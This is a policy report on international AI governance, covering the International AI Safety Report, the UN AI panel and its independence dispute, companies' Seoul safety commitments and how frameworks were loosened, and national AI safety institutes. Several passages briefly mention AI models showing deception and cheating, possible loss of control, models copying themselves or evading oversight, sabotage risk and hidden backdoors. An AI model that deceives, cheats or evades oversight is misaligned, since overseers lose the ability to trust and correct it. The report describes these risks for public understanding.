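The American definition is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the two dangers ministers named in Seoul, would not be "covered" unless it was also good at hacking.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the scientific survey that governments commissioned at Bletchley. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

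More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Specialists first commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from civil society and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate, and no government or company could veto a sentence. The UK institute provides much of the secretariat. The published list of countries that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States, although several of the writers work at American universities.

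The 2025 edition covered subjects including bias, copyright, privacy and the environment, as well as the dangers of frontier AI. It found that experts disagreed about whether progress in the coming years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. According to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the team then added shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. One came out in October 2025. Another, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), reviewed safeguards and risk management a month later.

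The 2026 edition focused on risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, but still struggled with tasks such as counting the objects in a picture.

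The most relevant finding for thresholds is that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. This is a more cautious standard than the one ministers had in mind in Seoul, since the companies acted without having shown that the danger was present. The difference between the two standards matters more as testing gets harder, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could now go unnoticed before release.

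Experts disagree mostly about the future. Bengio and colleagues think progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically, for instance if AI begins to accelerate AI research. A government that expects slow progress can set a threshold and revise it every few years, but one that expects a sudden acceleration would want to act well before a model becomes dangerous.

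Experts also remain divided over loss of control. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article mentions early signs of deception and cheating among models. These signs weaken the argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, but they do not settle whether AI will ever be capable enough for humans to lose control of it.

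### The UN panel and the dispute over its independence

The United Nations has its own, broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

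The United States tried to stop the appointments to the UN's artificial intelligence panel in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while 117 countries voted in favour. Desmarais (2026) reported that China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour. Despite the US objection, two of the panel's members are American.

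The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, observes that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds. However, the developers define those thresholds themselves, without a standard test or any outside check. Government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. The panel plans to publish a full report in 2027.

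The panel also describes how quickly tests go out of date. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A threshold based on such a score could become meaningless within about a year, because almost every new model would exceed it.

Critics soon questioned how independent the panel is. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. The panel's report also contains no declarations of members' interests. The UN General Assembly (2025) had required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, so the complaint is mainly that the public cannot see what they disclosed.

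Tucker and colleagues also object to the content. The panel's job includes recording scientific disagreement, but it presents a "broad consensus" without saying where members differ. It warns that developers test their own products, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers. The critics also suspect that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe reflects the research interests of prominent members. They say none of this proves improper influence. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so is not hostile to the idea.

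Governments disagreed about what independence should mean for the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works, while richer countries strongly opposed this. Most governments agreed that big technology companies should not influence the panel, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones.

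The AI panel is usually compared with the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. That gives governments a stake in the findings, but it is slow, and a full cycle of climate reports takes six to seven years. The AI panel has to report every year, so a similar procedure would not work. The drawback is that its members have to write their own rules, because the resolution that created the panel was vague about them. Britain urged them to publish those rules, which seems the easiest way to answer many of the critics.

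The objection about evidence is harder to answer, since much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies. The panel could at least say which findings rely on developers' own claims. The critics have a point that the panel doesn't explain its emphasis on catastrophe, but it also writes at length about child safety, jobs and the thousands of languages in which AI works poorly.

### Has agreement on evidence produced agreement on thresholds?

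International coordination has so far produced more agreement on what to worry about than on when to act. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among AI policy specialists in July 2026. The participants saw growing agreement on the risks, in part because the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel cover many of the same ones. They noted that the report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. This suggests shared evidence can influence a government even when it signs no agreement.

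The two reports share contributors, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. Bengio leads both, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel both deliberately avoid proposing thresholds. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the panel's co-chairs declined to make any because they thought it would politicise their evidence. This rightly leaves governments to set the thresholds. Ministers took on that task in Seoul but did not finish it.

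More research alone would probably not get states to agree on thresholds. Suppose two governments agree that a model would raise an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1% to 2%. One might forbid the model's release, while the other might accept the risk because the model also speeds up vaccine research. Participants in the Paris session recognised that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which depends on values as well as facts.

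As a result, a model can count as serious in the United States but not in the EU, or the reverse. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example above falls below the EU's threshold, but if it were exceptionally good at hacking, it could be a covered frontier model in the United States. The larger model is above the EU's threshold but might not interest the National Security Agency. Neither rule tests directly for the two capabilities that ministers named in Seoul.

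Governments could make progress without settling their differences over values if they first agreed on how to measure those capabilities. Two countries that use the same test can still set different thresholds, but each would understand what the other's threshold means. In July 2026, the UN panel found no comparable evaluation standards across countries, more than two years after ministers in Seoul said their institutes would share test data and work on common guidelines.

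## What have AI companies promised governments, and have they kept their word?

Since 2023, leading AI companies have made about half a dozen sets of voluntary promises to governments. The most demanding came at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess severe risks and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep at a tolerable level. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that made these promises had published a framework, but some of the largest have since weakened what they said about holding models back.

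### The Bletchley statement on testing

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the EU and nine companies backed a plan to work together on testing the next generation of models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China did not join the plan. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

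The companies promised very little. They recognised the importance of working with governments on tests for risks to national security, safety and society, and acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out such tests. The governments took on more, accepting a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where people would use the model. Nobody specified which models a company would hand over, how long testers would have, or what should happen after a bad result.

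Some people nevertheless understood the plan as a promise of early access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes four developers as agreeing at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. It repeats a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK institute that access. The published statement contains no such promise. If the four made one privately, three were slow to keep it. Institutes have since obtained early access mostly through agreements with individual companies.

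### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). The 20 include three Chinese developers (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), even though China's government did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul.

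The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has three "outcomes". The first is that companies manage the risks of their frontier models. To achieve it, they promised to do five things:

- Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how they chose them and give specific examples. It should be possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.
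- Describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including how they will protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.
- Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can keep its risks below the threshold.
- Keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to enable someone with no training in biology to produce a known virus. If it finds that a new model gives enough help to do this, it adds filters to block such answers and tests again. It can release the model if the filters work, but has promised not to if they keep failing. The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the filters are good enough. It should consider the views of outside evaluators and its home government, but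 again only "as appropriate".

For the second outcome, accountability, companies assign roles and resources to the work and keep their internal rules under review. For the third, transparency, they publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They also explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing their models. A company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

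The only promise with a deadline was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they announce the change publicly and give their reasons. Whether a company breaks its word by loosening its framework therefore depends partly on whether it explains the change.

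### Hiroshima, New Delhi and the White House

The leaders of the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley testing statement. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that year. It contains eleven actions. Some concern severe risk, and include finding and reducing dangers throughout a model's life and protecting its weights. Others concern personal data, intellectual property and the labelling of AI-generated content. The code does not ask companies to set risk thresholds.

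In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but they describe their own practices and can take part without changing them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies, treats reporting under the G7 process as one indicator of how openly a company shares information.

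The companies' next summit promises had little to do with severe risk. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026, developers promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve evaluations in different languages and settings. IAPS called the commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul. Better multilingual testing is still useful, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might well answer it in another language.

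On 29 September 2026, after a series of safety failures that summer, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects President Trump's order that day for the government to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The signatories also agreed to run regular stress tests, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence As Tech Leaders Agree To Self-Police* (Leong, 2026). Jeff Bezos attended, but Amazon did not sign.

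Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it has no legal force. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". The White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is firmer than the Seoul text on outside evaluators. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

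| Promise | Date | Does it concern severe risk? | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | Partly | Manage risks throughout a model's life, label AI content, protect data |
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | Mostly | Work with governments on testing |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Yes | Publish a framework, set thresholds, hold back models that are too risky |
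| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | No | Share information on how people use AI, improve multilingual evaluations |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Adopt internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight |

### Who published a safety framework

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before companies made the promise at the Seoul summit. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. Most of the rest came out around the February 2025 deadline.

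Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones.

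At least two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had no public framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute urged both to publish one. Z.ai leaves the matter to government guidance, an approach the institute's review panel called "complete passivity". Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice supply theirs to the AI Office. That would satisfy European regulators but would not keep the promise made in Seoul to publish a framework.

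A company that has stopped training frontier models could argue that the commitments no longer apply to it, since they cover only frontier AI. This might be a reasonable excuse for a smaller developer, but a company that relied on it would need to say so publicly. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the company thought it was exempt or had neglected its commitments. The companies that missed the deadline without an explanation broke a clear promise.

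### How strong the frameworks are

The most detailed study of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scores all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it does not mention and 100% for one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

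The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so the companies could close much of the gap themselves.

| Company | Score for its framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Grade for safety frameworks, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
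| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No framework | D− |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against an ideal that goes well beyond the Seoul text, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. They describe the low scores as perhaps natural in such a young field. They also read only the frameworks, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy, or badly despite good practices it had not written down. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

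Some of the criteria closely match what companies promised in Seoul. The companies had agreed to set thresholds that somebody could check, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without saying what they would measure. They did better on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

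The frameworks did much less to let anyone challenge those decisions. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audits of how the company manages risk. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. This is a serious weakness, because outsiders can hardly confirm that a model is below a threshold if the developer controls both the threshold and the report.

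The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so a bad grade does not show that either broke them.

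The overall grades are at best a rough guide to compliance, because they also reflect matters such as military work and user privacy, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant here, and they put the companies in roughly the same order as the SaferAI study did.

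Seven companies made an earlier set of voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well all 16 had kept them. The six highest scorers, each with at least 66%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The first seven companies to sign generally did better than the later ones, although the first two groups had both had more than 15 months to comply.

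The study attributes this to the first companies' business practices, which already fitted the promises better. The same is probably true of Seoul, where three of the leading developers had frameworks before they promised to write them. Companies seem to keep voluntary promises most reliably when the promises describe what they already do, so a high rate of compliance may be weak evidence that a promise changed anything.

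### Late and missing test reports

Companies usually publish their safety test results in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies a new model. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without one. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its own framework to share evaluation results.

xAI might answer that the framework it had published in February 2025 was only a draft and that the final version came in August. But if the draft does not count, xAI missed the Seoul deadline by six months. Either way it failed to do something it had promised.

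It is less clear whether Google broke its commitments. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published the model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, while Google maintained that it was meeting them. Companies had promised in Seoul to assess a model before deploying it and to report its capabilities and limits publicly, but they set no deadline for the report. Google could therefore have complied with the wording even though it published the card after release. The critics had a stronger case that Google went against the purpose of the commitments, because people were already using the model before Google published its test results.

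### Frameworks that companies later loosened

xAI's final framework was weaker than its draft in several respects. The company had said it would have outside experts attack its safeguards to look for weaknesses, and it dropped this. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and changed this to "may notify". It also removed specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. By then it had released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

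Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. There could be one, for instance if xAI had concluded that the original thresholds measured the wrong thing. But in Seoul the companies promised to explain any changes to their approach, so a company that loosens its framework without explanation breaks that promise even if the change is sensible.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards or pause. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that no longer includes the commitment to pause, and it explained the change.

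Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it found the capability levels much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited research by the think tank RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

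The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also adds a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will grade its own progress toward them.

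Anthropic's original commitment was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They were critical of the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

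Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The footnote is a partial defence against the charge of broken commitments, but Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding.

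The timing of the new policy also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the resulting risks. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, though, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2023).

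Anthropic kept its Seoul promise to explain changes, but it is less clear whether it has kept its promise to hold back dangerous models. Under its new policy, it could publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, on the grounds that its competitors are just as dangerous. That would be very hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, so it has weakened the promise but would break it only by releasing such a model.

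The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies made their restraint depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, told the institute that companies now plan to release systems even when it is "demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Conditions of this kind can weaken everyone's safeguards at once. If three developers each promise strict safeguards unless a rival releases an equally capable model without them, then as soon as one does, the other two may lower theirs without breaking any promise. Competitive pressure was just as real when the companies signed the Seoul commitments, but they did not make those conditional on what competitors would do.

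Shortly before the July 2026 index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three would require other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms each side could verify. They have not specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ends.

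Companies have sometimes shown restraint that no written rule required. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and could write programs to exploit them. It did so even though that February's version of its policy had dropped earlier references to cyber operations. The decision is good evidence that the company will hold back a model it considers dangerous, but it does little to show that written commitments are the reason.

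### Why vague promises survive

Companies can break a specific promise more easily than a vague one. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and listed several failures. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the failures posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

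A simple count of broken promises would make the company with the most specific promises look worst, even though outsiders know about its failures only because it set a standard and reported against it. A company that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would have had no breach to report. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" at the most important points, including the decision to pause, so a company can comply with those provisions whatever it does.

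Legislators have started to give the frameworks legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. But Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law may make companies more careful to follow their frameworks, but it also gives them a reason to include fewer enforceable commitments.

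## What is an AI safety institute, and how do the national ones differ?

An AI safety institute is a technical body, inside government or close to it, that tests advanced AI models, researches ways to make them safer and advises ministers on the risks. Britain announced the first one in October 2023, and about a dozen governments now have or plan something similar. Most of these bodies cannot order a developer to do anything. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which is also a regulator.

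Developers choose their own risk thresholds and run their own tests. Without an institute, a minister who wants to know whether a new model could help terrorists has to rely largely on the company selling it. An institute employs researchers who can examine the model themselves. If they can get instructions for making a nerve agent from it despite its safeguards, they can warn the government and tell the developer, which may fix the fault, but they usually can't stop the release.

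### How Britain built its institute

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the British government set aside an initial £100 million in April 2023. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, with Hogarth still as chair.

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It therefore has no separate legal existence, and ministers can change its remit without asking Parliament. Being part of a department made the institute quick to set up, but gives it little protection from a government that wants it to do different work.

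The institute has about 200 staff, according to an advertisement for its director on the recruitment site Jobsgopublic. More than 100 are technical specialists, many from leading AI companies and universities. It pays less than those companies but can offer researchers early access to models from several competing developers, which no single company could.

Its budget was £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year. In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) allotted £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of about 9% before inflation, and described this as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026, increasing the four-year total by half. Spread evenly over those four years, the new money would raise the annual budget to about £90 million, which is a lot for a public testing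 body but well below the cost of building one leading AI system.

The institute tests models before and after release, studies how to make them safer and gives grants to outside researchers. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use.

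In November 2026 the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning came in a letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who asked the institute to publish it. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and gave it the job of drafting international standards for the G20 to discuss, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

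This closeness to power can create conflicts of interest. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with helping to build the institute and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres and investment. Nothing suggests that the advisory job affected any test. But a country that wants AI companies to invest has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, and Leung helped to attract investment while working for the institute that tests their models.

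### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change also narrowed its remit. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that the institute stopped focusing on bias, copyright and freedom of speech, and that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, objected. By July the institute was recruiting people to study how criminals use AI for phishing, social engineering and writing malicious code.

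That autumn, Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, took a more senior job at DSIT, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His interim replacement was Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read the appointment as a further step toward security and defence and away from safety.

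Hersey's reading fits the appointment better than it fits the institute's research. In 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed as research subjects whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can keep control of those that don't, and whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. Most researchers would call these safety questions. It also studied how AI might influence people's views. The institute therefore gave up much of its work on everyday social harms but kept its work on loss of control, which its November letter was largely about.

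In August 2026 the government appointed the next permanent director, Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and longtime government adviser who had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He too came from outside the intelligence services.

### The American centre and its three names

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and rarely regulates. Congress provided the institute with up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain had set aside a year earlier. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before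 and after release.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The centre stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

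Some observers thought little had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". This was partly right. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. But it now also works explicitly for American companies against foreign competitors and foreign rules. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes these among its tasks:

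- Compare American systems with those of "adversary" countries, and track how widely people adopt foreign ones.
- Look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems.
- Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.
- Help to ensure American dominance of international standards.

The centre has acted on the first of these. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models that it could test without an agreement with their developers. According to NIST, the centre also has an agreement to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying.

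The last two tasks are hard to reconcile with the centre's role as the American member of the Network. Officials from other countries who want to make a shared testing method a legal requirement have to discuss it with a body instructed to resist such requirements. The two sides can still agree on how to measure a capability, since this commits nobody to a rule.

CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after President Trump's order of 29 September to drop the term "AI". The order was part of a campaign that *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces to the president's dislike of the word "artificial". By the next day, NIST had renamed its general page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017). Despite its new name, the centre does not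 deal only with superintelligence in the usual sense, AI far more capable than people. Its first tasks are almost word for word those that SSTI, an innovation policy organisation, reproduced after the 2025 renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI". The second renaming therefore seems to have changed much less than the first.

The centre is now one of several federal bodies concerned with dangerous models. It leads only unclassified evaluations, and it is supposed to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. The centre could conclude that a model is a severe cyber risk, but the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the government treats it as one. In October the president also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), which makes it even harder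 for foreign governments to know which American body to contact.

### How the other bodies compare

Governments elsewhere have mostly adapted organisations they already had. Japan, Singapore and South Korea put their institutes inside existing technology agencies or research centres. France went furthest. Its institute, INESIA, has no staff of its own in the usual sense and coordinates four public bodies that already worked on cybersecurity, computer science, product testing and online platforms. India chose a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre commissions work from universities and other partners.

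| Body | Parent body | Founded | Resources | Legal powers over developers | Main work | Regular access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | £66 million in 2025/26; about 200 staff | None | Testing, safety research, advice | Yes, by agreement |
| US centre | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | November 2023 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None | Security testing, voluntary standards, assessing foreign models | Yes, by agreement |
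| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | About 30 staff in 2025, with plans to grow | None | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) | None known |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 | None | Research on testing and safer models | None known |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned at launch | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Evaluation, policy research | None known |
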